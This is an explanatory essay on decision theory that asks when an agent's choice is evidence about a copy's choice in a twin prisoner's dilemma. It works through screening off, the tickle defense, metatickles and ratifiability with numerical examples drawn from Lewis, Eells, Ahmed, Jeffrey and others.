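# Does your choice still tell you anything about a copy's choice? Self-knowledge, differing observations and screening off

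## The question: when is your choice evidence about a copy's choice?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain of the outcome. One long dispute concerns choices that are evidence about something they cannot affect. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You can take two boxes or only the second, and a predictor has already guessed which you will do. The first box holds a thousand dollars. The second holds a million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and otherwise nothing. The contents are fixed before you choose, but taking only the second box is good evidence that it holds the million.

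A closely related case replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Two agents who think alike choose in separate rooms, and each can ask whether her choice is evidence about the other's. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) argued that the two cases are the same problem. His reason was that a good way to predict your choice is to watch a replica of you in a replica of your situation, and a fellow prisoner who thinks as you do is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

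Your choice is supposed to be evidence about a copy's choice because the two of you reason alike. But you usually know something about your own reasoning before you act, and you may have seen things that your copy has not. Either kind of knowledge could make your choice weaker evidence about the copy's, or no evidence at all.

### Two copies and a dollar

A copy, or twin, is a second agent who makes decisions the same way you do, where neither of you can causally affect the other at the time of choice. A near copy differs from you in small ways. Suppose you and your copy each have a button that costs whoever presses it $1 and gives the other $3. You cannot communicate, and you will never play again. Each of you cares only about your own money and values every dollar equally. Your winnings are as follows:

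| | Copy pays | Copy keeps her dollar |
|---|---|---|
| You pay | +$2 | −$1 |
| You keep your dollar | +$3 | $0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the dollar leaves you $1 better off in either column, but you both do better if both pay than if both keep. Writers on the subject call paying "cooperating" and keeping "defecting". The amounts come from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, which uses them for a group of three people.

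Finnveden also assumes that nothing you do shows up in what the other agent observes before choosing. This rules out cases where your copy pays because she has predicted that you will pay and wants to respond in kind, so that your choice matters through her beliefs about you. The same assumption holds here, so any link between the two choices comes from the similarity of the two agents.

### Three ways to evaluate the act

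Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, where x stands for everything you have observed, an EDT agent picks the act a that maximizes

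EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o),

with the sum running over the outcomes o. You add "I did a" to what you already know and work out how well off you should then expect to be. The x in the formula is easy to overlook. An act is never evidence in the abstract, only evidence on top of what the agent has already taken in.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Your choice cannot affect your copy's choice, so if you follow CDT, you give the copy's choice the same probability whichever act you are considering.

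Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. Under FDT, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision function everywhere it is computed. An exact copy in the same situation computes the same function, so an FDT agent who imagines paying also imagines her copy paying. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between the two agents subjunctive dependence.

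### How strong the evidence must be

Write p for the probability that your copy pays given that you pay, and q for the probability that she pays given that you keep your dollar. The evidential link, d, is the difference between them:

d = P(copy pays | you pay) − P(copy pays | you keep) = p − q.

Finnveden defines the quantity in the same way. If you pay, you lose $1 for certain and receive $3 with probability p, so you expect 3p − 1 dollars. If you keep your dollar you expect 3q. Paying is better by

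(3p − 1) − 3q = 3d − 1.

An EDT agent therefore pays when 3d > 1, or d > 1/3. Here are three cases, each with example values of p and q.

| d | p | q | Expected if you pay | Expected if you keep | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $2.00 | $0.00 | +$2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | $1.25 | $0.75 | +$0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $0.65 | $1.35 | −$0.70 |

Other values of p and q with the same difference would change the fourth and fifth columns but not the last. Your copy being very likely to pay doesn't give you a reason to pay. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, you can be fairly confident of receiving $3, but d is only 0.1, so an EDT agent keeps her dollar.

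Lewis states an equivalent threshold in terms of average reliability, which is the average of the probability that the replica matches you if you do one thing and the probability that she matches you if you do the other. This average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the button example the average is (1 + d)/2 and r is 1/3, so the condition is again d > 1/3, which means the replica must match you more than two times in three. With Lewis's own prizes, a thousand dollars and a million, r is 0.001 and the average only has to exceed 0.5005, so very weak evidence can be enough when one prize is so much larger than the other. Lewis adds that when r is high and the replica is poor, conceptions of rationality don't conflict, since on any of them you should keep your money. This is the case for a near copy with d = 0.1 in the button example.

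The rule is this simple because paying costs $1 whatever the copy does. Not every prisoner's dilemma has that form. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, staying silent adds one year to your prison sentence if your partner is silent and three if she confesses. With a partner who is 80% likely to match your choice, you should expect 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 if you confess, so an EDT agent stays silent. But the minimum d at which an EDT agent stays silent now depends on how likely your partner is to stay silent even if you confess. It falls from about 0.43 to about 0.29 as that chance rises from zero to a half.

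### Why a CDT agent never pays

Suppose a CDT agent thinks her copy will pay with probability s. She holds s fixed and expects 3s − 1 from paying and 3s from keeping, so she finds paying worse by $1 for every s and every d, including d = 1. Lewis accepted this conclusion. He thought it rational to defect however alike the two partners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the disagreement as two differences in average utility. The first is the difference between agents who in fact act one way and agents who act the other way. The second is the difference between the average if an outside intervention made everyone act one way and the average if it made everyone act the other way. In the button example the first difference is 3d − 1 and the second is −1, so the dispute is entirely about the term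 3d.

The textbook chapter's argument for leaving it out carries over easily. Suppose a friend has already seen what your copy did and wants you to end up with as much money as possible. Your friend will advise you to keep your dollar whether or not the copy paid. You know what the advice would be, so you might as well follow it now. An evidential decision theorist can answer that when d = 1 you also know that the two choices will match. A friend who saw the copy pay would be urging you toward an outcome you are certain will not occur, in which you get $3 and the copy takes a loss. Neither side has refuted the other's point, and the debate remains open.

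We can leave that debate open here, because the size of d has to be settled first. An EDT agent pays only if d is large enough, so she has to know d before she can apply her rule. If d is zero given everything she knows, she keeps her dollar, just as a CDT agent does.

### The link depends on what you know

Screening off is the standard name for the way one piece of knowledge can make another useless as evidence. K screens off A from B when

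P(B | A, K) = P(B | K).

Let A be your choice and B your copy's. K screens off A from B if, once you know K, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. In that case, p equals q and d is zero.

An artificial case shows how this can happen. Suppose you know that you and your copy came from the same template, which was equally likely to be generous or stingy. Agents from the generous template pay nine times in ten, and agents from the stingy one pay once in ten. Given the template, the two choices are independent. If you pay, you probably came from the generous template, and so did your copy. The probability that she pays is 0.82 if you pay and 0.18 if you keep your dollar, so d is 0.64 and paying is better by $0.92.

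Now someone shows you the record, and you learn that the template was the generous one. Your copy will pay with probability 0.9 whether or not you pay, so your choice gives you no further evidence about hers, and d has dropped to zero. The copy hasn't changed, and neither has how often agents like the two of you agree. But an EDT agent who would have paid before learning this one fact now keeps her dollar.

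More knowledge can also strengthen the link. Finnveden describes an agent for whom d is 0.5 because she is unsure whether a certain claim is true. If it is true, her choice and the other agent's are perfectly correlated, and if it is false, they are unconnected. Learning that it is true raises d to 1. With the sums in the button example, this would raise the advantage of paying from $0.50 to $2.

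A record of how often copies agree therefore does not settle whether your choice is evidence about your copy's. An outside observer who had watched many pairs might rightly say that they match 82% of the time. The agent making the choice needs the probability of a match given what she knows, and she may know a good deal that the observer does not. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, distinguishes these two probabilities in Newcomb's problem, then adds a condition that makes them equal. For a case to count as a Newcomb problem, he requires that nothing the participant knows should change her estimate of how likely the prediction is to be correct, given either choice. This includes private knowledge, such as a first inclination toward one box or the fact that she has just recalled Nozick's arguments for two.

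For copies who match with probability R whichever act you choose, Neal's condition would keep d at 2R − 1 no matter what you learned about yourself. He allows a small margin, since no real case would meet the condition exactly. The condition is reasonable as part of the definition of a puzzle, and Neal wants it because he is looking for cases in which EDT and CDT conflict. (He himself thinks you should defect in a prisoner's dilemma.) But someone who actually faces her copy has to find out whether the condition holds, because she cannot stipulate it.

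### What you have to settle first

Two sorts of knowledge could upset it, and they work differently.

Your choice is evidence about your copy's choice because she is built as you are. For the same reason, whatever you learn about your own reasoning is also information about hers. Self-knowledge might therefore stop your choice from being evidence, by giving you in advance, as the template record did, everything your choice could have revealed about hers.

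A different problem can arise when you observe something your copy doesn't. Suppose the lamp in your room is lit and the lamp in hers is dark. Your choice is good evidence about what an agent like you does on seeing a lit lamp, but it may be weaker evidence about what such an agent does on seeing a dark one. This is so even if you both lack special insight into your own minds.

Before you use your choice as evidence, then, you have four things to check, in this order:

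1. Whether your beliefs and desires, as far as you know them, already contain the evidence that your choice would give. The argument that they do is known as the tickle defense.
2. Whether you can predict your own choice before you make it, and if so what the choice itself can add.
3. Whether you know the program that you and your copy both run, and whether knowing the program amounts to knowing what it will output.
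4. Whether your copy has observed something different from what you have, and whether the difference matters to the decision.

The first three concern what you know about yourself, ordered from knowledge most people have to knowledge few people could have. The fourth comes last because you need some idea of how you and your copy decide before you can judge whether a lamp matters to your copy's decision. The test at each step is to add what you know to the conditions on both sides of d, recalculate the difference, and see whether it is still above 1/3.

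## First check: knowing your own beliefs and desires

Before you decide whether to pay, you already know a good deal about what you want and expect. If that knowledge includes everything you could learn about your copy from your choice, then your choice gives you no further evidence and d is zero. This argument is called the tickle defense, and philosophers first developed it to rescue EDT from some embarrassing medical examples.

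### The chewing-gum gene

Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, discusses one such example, due to Yudkowsky. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study explains why. A gene makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself protects against abscesses a little. The death rates are as follows:

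| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew | 99% | 11% |

Chewing is better for you in either column. But deciding to chew looks like evidence that you have the gene. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have it. An EDT agent who reasons from these figures puts her risk of dying at about 81% if she chews and 20% if she doesn't, so she doesn't chew and loses the gum's protection. In an older example, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Almost everyone thinks abstaining in these cases is a mistake, so the cases seem to count against EDT.

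According to the defense, the gene presumably gets people to chew by giving them a craving, and you can tell whether you have one. Suppose 90% of people with the craving have the gene, 10% of people without it do, and the gene has no other influence on who chews. If you feel the craving, your risk is 81% if you chew and 90% if you don't. If you don't feel it, your risk is 16% if you chew and 20% if you don't. An EDT agent now chews either way, because once it knows whether it has the craving, chewing is no further evidence that it has the gene.

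The name comes from an imaginary signal. In Huttegger's version (*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, 2023), you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the predictor in Newcomb's problem has put the million in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, you learn nothing more about the money from your choice of boxes.

Real agents get no such tickle, but Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own mind can do the same work. His argument has two main premises:

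1. The common cause leads a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which the act is best, and the agent believes this.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes out the steps that follow. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause, A the act, and S the thing she fears, such as cancer in the smoking lesion. By the first premise, the cause makes no difference to the act once T is settled:

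P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).

Independence runs both ways, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause:

P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A).

The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, so P(S | T, A) = P(S | T). The agent knows T, by the second premise, so her beliefs and desires screen off her act from the thing she fears.

Ahmed later defended EDT with a similar pair of premises in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The first is that the feared condition produces the act only through the desires and beliefs the agent has before she decides. The second is that she already knows enough about those desires and beliefs to learn nothing new about them from her act. This is a little weaker than Eells's second premise, because she needn't know her whole mind.

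Eells and Ahmed drew opposite conclusions about copies. Eells held that a properly applied evidential theory gives the same prescriptions as CDT, which would mean keeping your dollar. Ahmed thinks the medical cases fail as counterexamples to EDT. But Schwarz (2021) reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that Ahmed accepts some prisoner's dilemmas as realistic cases in which EDT and CDT conflict and an EDT agent cooperates. Whether Ahmed can consistently hold both views depends on what you and your copy have in common.

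### From the gene to the copy

The figures in this example are invented. You and your copy share a temperament, which is equally likely to be trusting or wary. It shapes the beliefs and desires each of you has when facing the button. A trusting agent pays with probability 0.9 and a wary one with probability 0.1. Given the temperament, the two choices are independent.

If you don't know your temperament, the arithmetic is the same as for the generous and stingy templates, so d is 0.64 and paying is better by $0.92. With the templates, you needed someone to show you a record, but here you only have to know yourself. If you know that you are trusting, your copy will pay with probability 0.9 whatever you do, so you expect $1.70 if you pay and $2.70 if you keep your dollar. If you know that you are wary, you expect −$0.70 and $0.30. In both cases d is zero and an EDT agent keeps her dollar. Armendt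 (1988), who defends CDT, grants in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* that an EDT agent who met Eells's conditions would defect against her twin in the basic version of the problem.

The weak point is the assumption that the two choices are independent, which is strange for copies. You get from your temperament to your act by asking how strong the evidence is, comparing it with the price of the button, and perhaps worrying about whether Lewis was right. Your copy reasons the same way. If some trusting agents pay and others don't, the difference may come partly from how they reason, and you and your copy may have that in common too.

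So let us change this one assumption. With probability r, the remaining step of reasoning is also shared, and it gives both of you the same result. Otherwise the two results are independent as before. Whether the step is shared has no bearing on what its result is. Suppose you know that you are trusting. Then

P(copy pays | you pay) = r + 0.9(1 − r),

P(copy pays | you keep) = 0.9(1 − r),

and the difference is r. If you know that you are wary, 0.1 replaces 0.9 in both lines, and the difference is again r. For someone who doesn't know her temperament, d is r + 0.64(1 − r).

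| r | d, temperament unknown | d, temperament known | Advantage of paying, unknown | Advantage of paying, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | +$0.92 | −$1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.20 | +$1.14 | −$0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | +$1.46 | +$0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |

Knowing your temperament removes 0.64(1 − r) from the link, which is the part due to temperament. The rest remains, because you can't tell from your temperament which choice the shared reasoning will lead to. An EDT agent who knows her temperament still pays if r is above 1/3.

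Eells ignored anything like r because, as Khan reports, he assumed the agent believes that the common cause has too little influence to affect which act is correct given her beliefs and desires. Whatever made her rational, such as her training and her genes, would overwhelm it. That assumption is sensible in medical cases like the chewing-gum gene, since a gene for a craving need not affect how you weigh evidence. But whatever made you rational also made your copy rational in the same way, so Eells's reason supports taking shared reasoning into account here.

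Ahmed can therefore consistently hold that an EDT agent chews the gum and also cooperates with a sufficiently similar partner, as long as some of the similarity lies in the reasoning. For two strangers who both happen to be trusting, r may be close to zero. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* claims that most supposed Newcomb-like problems in everyday life disappear once one accounts for screening off, and the top row of the table shows how that would happen.

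A follower of Eells might reply that a rational agent knows her reasoning too. Armendt's summary of the defense does include awareness of one's own deliberation as well as one's beliefs and desires. But knowing how your deliberation will end requires much stronger self-knowledge than knowing that you are trusting or that you want gum.

### How well you have to know yourself

The premise that you know your own beliefs and desires is also open to doubt. Schwarz sees no good reason to think that every rational agent has full information about what she wants. Ahmed had suggested that an agent without this information couldn't apply a decision rule at all. Schwarz answers that the agent only has to choose the act that is in fact best by her beliefs and desires, and that it is easy to imagine someone who reliably does this while knowing nothing about either. He adds that, according to many popular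 psychological theories, people do act on desires they are unaware of.

In the temperament model we can work out how much self-knowledge it takes to stop an EDT agent from paying. If r is zero, so that temperament is the only link, and you are 90% sure that you are trusting, d is still 0.39 and an EDT agent pays. The link remains because keeping your dollar would surprise you, and would lower your confidence that you are trusting from 90% to 50%. d falls below 1/3, and the agent stops paying, only when you are more than about 92% sure. At 99%, d is 0.07. With a cheaper button or a larger gift, you would have to be surer still before you stopped paying.

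Another version of the defense doesn't rely on introspection. Oesterheld points out that the people in the chewing-gum study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses. If the gene made them chew, it did so by making them want gum. But you have read the study and are applying EDT to it. If that reasoning leads you to refuse the gum, your refusal is no evidence about whether you have the gene. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on.

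Ahmed has a related argument, which Schwarz reconstructs. Suppose you know that smoking would be bad news and that you would abstain only for this reason. Then abstaining would show that you follow EDT, not that you lack the gene, so smoking wouldn't be bad news after all. Schwarz isn't sure he follows every step, and he offers a version of the smoking lesion that seems to escape the argument. The gene causes such an overwhelming desire to smoke that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this and can't tell by introspection. Since all carriers smoke, abstaining would be excellent news, so if you follow EDT, you abstain, even though smoking would do you no harm. Schwarz thinks the case looks coherent but isn't fully convinced.

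Even if the argument from reasons works in the medical cases, it doesn't stop your choice from being evidence about your copy's choice. Oesterheld's general principle is that if you act only because of some reason X, your act is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about X. The people in the gum study had not thought about EDT, but your copy has. If you pay because of an argument about correlated choices, she is considering the same argument.

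### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* considers an extreme case of not knowing one's own desires. He thinks the original smoking lesion problem makes no sense for EDT agents, because it requires people with the lesion to smoke more often than others, but EDT agents who accepted the story would all abstain. So he describes a population of EDT agents for whom the difficulty remains.

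The agents are robots. One part of each robot holds its beliefs about the world, and another part uses these beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate the best act. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the second part's calculations. Half the robots, the smoke-lovers, value smoking at +10, and the other half value it at −1 because it costs something. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every one of them, whether it smokes or not. The robots know all this, but no robot knows which kind it is. Every robot also has a tiny chance of smoking at random.

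If EDT smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list, and they would hold back. If they smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence, and they would start to smoke. They settle slightly above the random rate. With Demski's figures, they smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots, so 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, and a smoke-lover expects −50 whether it smokes or not. EDT smoke-lovers therefore hardly ever smoke, although each would gain 10 by smoking and it wouldn't affect whether the hunter comes, whereas a CDT smoke-lover smokes. Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he doesn't think it's an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems, or a bad model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

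Treutlein, in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, replied that the same ignorance can also mislead a CDT agent. In his case a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to kill it, −90 from smoking if not, and 0 from abstaining. The other robots never have any reason to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows EDT takes its own smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover, expects 10, and smokes, which Treutlein considers the right choice. A CDT smoke-lover gives even odds to being of either kind, expects −40, and abstains. (Another commenter thought that abstaining was right, given what that robot knows.)

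Treutlein attributes the problem to how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover allows that it may not be a smoke-lover, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities for that possibility. It therefore gets what he calls "back-handed" information about its own utility function from its acts. He proposes that, for each kind a robot might be, it use that kind's utilities. All the robots would then do the same calculation and get the same answer, so they would learn nothing about their kind by acting on it. In Demski's original case, they would all find smoking better by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

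The diagnosis seems right, and it matters for copies. Suppose that trusting and wary agents differ only in what they value, and that none of them know which kind they are. If they calculate in Treutlein's way, they all reach the same answer, so temperament no longer links their choices, even without introspection. But you and your copy have now done the same calculation, which is a link of the kind that r measures.

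### Links that bypass beliefs and desires

A common cause might also act after you have decided. Armendt discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin problem, in which each prisoner may slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and the two prisoners' slips are correlated. Suppose you know that your copy has decided to keep her dollar, and you are 90% sure that you will decide the same. One time in ten, a jolt hits both rooms and makes you both do the opposite of what you decided. If you find that you have paid, there is a 50% chance that the jolt caused it, in which case she has paid too. If you find that you have kept your dollar, the chance of a jolt is about 1%. So d is about 0.49, and knowing your beliefs and desires won't reduce it, because the jolt doesn't act through them.

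Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defended EDT using assumptions about rational deliberation. In a passage Armendt quotes, they argue that the more such slips enforce a correlation, the less appropriate it is to apply standards of rational choice. Armendt replies that deliberation still has a point as long as the slips don't make the act inevitable. Ahmed's answer to a similar smoking case is better. He argues that if your hand may slip, your real choice is whether to try. Your copy pays with probability 0.1 whether you try to pay or try to keep your dollar, so d is zero for the options you actually have.

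This answer doesn't help with a scenario that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents as one where Eells's defense does not apply. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a message that asks for $100 million and explains her rule, which is to send the message only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. An agent that gets the message and pays therefore has no scandal and loses $100 million, while one that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. An EDT agent pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Averaged over all cases,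 including those where no message is sent, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million, and one that would refuse loses only $0.6 million.

The agent can be in this position even if it knows its beliefs and desires perfectly. The scandal didn't give it those beliefs and desires, so the first premise of the defense fails. Before the message arrives, the agent's decision and the scandal are unrelated. The agent learns from the message that either it will pay or there is a scandal, but not both, so evidence about one is now evidence about the other. Only knowing in advance whether it will pay could screen off the payment.

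So a link can survive this check even if an agent would do badly to act on it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that the blackmail case supports Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news, but they prefer their own example, which needs no exotic predictor. A prisoner sees a red light, which is evidence that his captors will torture him, and can pay $1 to make the light show red in any later round. If he pays, the light becomes less informative and torture looks less likely, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but with an exact copy, FDT agents pay along with EDT agents. An EDT agent needs d to survive in order to pay her copy, but its survival won't persuade anyone who rejects EDT because of cases like these.

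### Does it matter what kind of link it is?

Oesterheld argues that correlations between similar reasoners differ in kind from those in medical cases. In the chewing-gum case, the correlation arises because a gene influences the decision. When two agents run the same decision algorithm, he says, the correlation may be logical, so that if one cooperates, this implies that every other implementation of the algorithm cooperates too. One can therefore disregard the first kind of correlation without disregarding the second. Some decision theories do this, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. An agent that follows timeless decision theory chews the gum and also cooperates with its copy.

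Those theories need a difference in kind like this, but the tickle argument doesn't. Screening off is a relation between probabilities, and it doesn't depend on whether the link behind them is causal or logical. In the temperament model, d equals r whether the shared step is a piece of logic that both copies must work out in the same way or a habit of thought that the same teacher drilled into both. A gene that affected how people weigh evidence but not their cravings would be a cause like any other gene, yet knowing your cravings would not screen it off.

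The tickle argument works only if the link runs through something you know. The chewing-gum gene acts on your desires, which you can often learn before you choose. Shared reasoning acts later, and you usually learn its result by finishing it. If you could know the result beforehand, even a logical link would disappear.

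## Second check: predicting your own choice

Suppose that, as you think about the button, you become nearly sure that you will pay. Your copy reasons as you do, so you are also nearly sure that she will pay, and it is unclear what more you could learn about her from your act. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge a metatickle. Unlike the tickle in the last section, it requires you to know where your deliberation is heading as well as which beliefs and desires you started with.

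Eells thought that an ideal EDT agent would acquire this knowledge just by deliberating. As Sobel (1986) describes the process in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, the agent works out the expected utility of each act, leans toward one of them, treats the leaning as new information, and recalculates. She repeats this until her beliefs, expected utilities and leanings stop changing. Eells held that by then her act is no longer evidence about anything she thinks it can't cause.

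Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out the standard version of EDT, reached a similar view without assuming a common cause. In passages that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey argues that you act on the beliefs and desires you have at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those you started with. He adds that a prisoner who knows his own decision already knows almost as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting.

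### Deciding and performing

Jeffrey distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. You might decide to pay and then have a stroke before you reach the button. Such accidents are rare, but because they are possible, you can know what you have decided and still ask what performing the act would be evidence of.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. You and your copy both run one decision procedure, and it gives the same output, "pay" or "keep", for both of you. You expect it to output "pay" with probability c. Each body then does the opposite of the output one time in a hundred, independently of the other. So

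P(copy pays | you pay) = [0.99²c + 0.01²(1 − c)] / [0.99c + 0.01(1 − c)],

P(copy pays | you keep) = (0.99 × 0.01) / [0.01c + 0.99(1 − c)].

The difference between them is d, and paying is better by 3d − 1 dollars, as before.

| c | Copy pays, if you pay | Copy pays, if you keep | d | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.010 | 0.09 | −$0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.96 | +$1.88 |
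| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.49 | +$0.47 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.09 | −$0.73 |

If you have no idea what the procedure will output, your act is excellent evidence of the output and therefore of what your copy does. But if you are 99.9% sure that the output is "pay" and you then keep your dollar, the most likely explanation is that your body failed to carry out the output. Your copy's body probably didn't fail, so she probably paid anyway.

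Confidence in either output therefore favors keeping your dollar. Seeing that keeping is better makes you more confident if you expected to keep, but less confident if you expected to pay. Keeping is better only if you are very confident, though. In this model, d falls below 1/3 only when c is below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey turned the idea into a rule for choosing. An option is ratifiable if, supposing you have finally decided on it, it looks at least as good as every other option. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." James Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* presents the rule in two stages. You discard the options that aren't ratifiable, then choose the remaining option with the highest expected utility.

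In the slip model, suppose you have decided to pay. Your copy will pay with probability 0.99 whether or not you slip, so you expect $1.97 if you do pay and $2.97 if you keep your dollar by accident, and paying isn't ratifiable. If you have decided to keep your dollar, your copy will pay with probability 0.01. You then expect $0.03 if you do keep it and −$0.97 if you pay by accident, so keeping is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted this result because he thought confessing was right in the prisoner's dilemma.

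Van Fraassen's case of correlated slips, from the last section, was an objection to this rule. Suppose your body and your copy's always slip together, so that your copy does the same as you even when you act by accident. Then whether you have decided to pay or to keep your dollar, you would get $2 by paying and nothing by keeping, so paying is the only ratifiable option.

The slips needn't be perfectly correlated for this to happen. If their correlation is ρ and the chance of each slip is unchanged, then

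d = [0.9604c(1 − c) + 0.0099ρ] / [0.9604c(1 − c) + 0.0099].

As you become certain of the output, c(1 − c) shrinks to zero and d approaches ρ. With a correlation ρ of 0.5 and c at 0.999, d is 0.54 and paying is better by $0.63. If ρ is above 1/3, an EDT agent will pay the dollar however confident she is about the output.

Jeffrey accepted the objection. According to Sobel, Jeffrey had endorsed ratifiability as a solution in 1981, but in the 1983 second edition of his book he wrote that the rule gave the right answer in many of the troublesome cases, "(alas! not all)". He still thought that confessing was right in van Fraassen's case, so he concluded that the rule was at fault. In his later chapter *Decision*, he again wrote that the rule "proved to break down in certain cases".

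Jeffrey considered van Fraassen's version more plausible than his own, but Sobel doubts this. A stroke or a truth drug might stop you from acting on your decision, but you would hardly expect the same thing to happen to the other prisoner at the same moment. A change of mind wouldn't count, because the decision is assumed to be final. Correlated slips are easier to imagine with copies, since two bodies built the same way may fail in the same way. In any case, as Sobel says, the objection only requires such a case to be possible.

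A different definition avoids the problem. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, counts an act as ratifiable if it has the best expected effects given the news that you perform it. To test paying, you evaluate both acts using p, the probability that your copy pays if you do. Paying is worth 3p − 1 and keeping is worth 3p, so paying is never ratifiable, even if every slip is shared. But to apply the definition you must first separate what your act can influence from what it can't, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid causal notions.

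### Which choice are you making?

Using slips to screen off a copy has a more basic problem. Ahmed's answer to correlated slips, that your real choice is whether to try, applies just as well when the slips are independent. Your copy pays with probability 0.99 if the procedure outputs "pay" and 0.01 if it outputs "keep". The difference is 0.98 whatever the value of c, as long as you aren't certain of the output. Deciding to pay is then worth $1.98, and deciding to keep your dollar is worth $0.02.

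So the slip model gives Jeffrey's result only if the options are bodily performances. This seems the wrong way to describe your situation, because when you deliberate you settle what to decide, and your decision is what you share with your copy. Being 99.9% sure of the output makes your performance weak evidence about your copy, but it doesn't weaken the link between your decision and hers.

Self-prediction can do more when the decisions may differ. *Decision* gives such a model for Newcomb's problem. You and the predictor each draw a ticket from the same urn. Your ticket determines your choice, and the predictor's ticket determines the prediction. The urn contains one-box and two-box tickets in an unknown proportion, and at first you consider every proportion equally likely. As you deliberate, your opinion about the proportion moves toward one end of the range.

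Suppose you and your copy draw from such an urn, with tickets marked "pay" and "keep". At first, the probability that she pays is 2/3 if you pay and 1/3 if you keep your dollar, so d is 1/3, exactly the value at which an EDT agent is indifferent. If your opinion then moves in the way Jeffrey describes until you are two-thirds sure that you will pay, d falls to 1/4 and you prefer to keep your dollar. When you are 90% sure, d is 0.09. With Newcomb's prizes, the threshold for d is only 0.001, so an EDT agent starts to prefer both boxes only when she is about 99.9% sure what she will do.

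In the urn model, you and your partner share a leaning. Once you know that leaning, your own draw is no evidence about hers, just as with the temperament in the last section. In the slip model, you share all of the reasoning, so you would have to know its result before your choice stopped being evidence about hers. A little self-prediction is therefore enough to stop an EDT agent from paying a partner with similar habits, but the link to a copy who goes through the same steps stays almost intact until the agent is close to certain of its own choice.

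### Jeffrey's second answer

After giving up ratifiability as a solution, Jeffrey argued that Newcomb problems aren't real decision problems. His complaint was that the person describing the problem specifies too much. For two copies who are equally likely to pay, the point is easy to derive. If P is the probability that either of them pays, and p and q are the probabilities that your copy pays if you pay and if you keep, then P = pP + q(1 − P), so

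P / (1 − P) = q / (1 − p).

If someone tells you p and q before you decide, you can usually work out how likely you are to pay. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.25, you are as likely to pay as not. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the odds are eight to one that you will pay.

*Decision* argues that in an ordinary decision, the probabilities of your acts change while you deliberate, but the probability of each outcome given each act stays the same. Jeffrey treats this constancy as the mark of seeing your act as a cause. He considers two prisoners, Alma and Boris, who are like bright children working separately on the same sum. Alma expects Boris to reach the same answer as she does, whatever it is. But as she becomes surer of her own answer, the probability that Boris confesses given that she does, or given that she doesn't, also changes. Jeffrey concludes that she is ignorant of what is already moving her,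 rather than really undecided between two acts.

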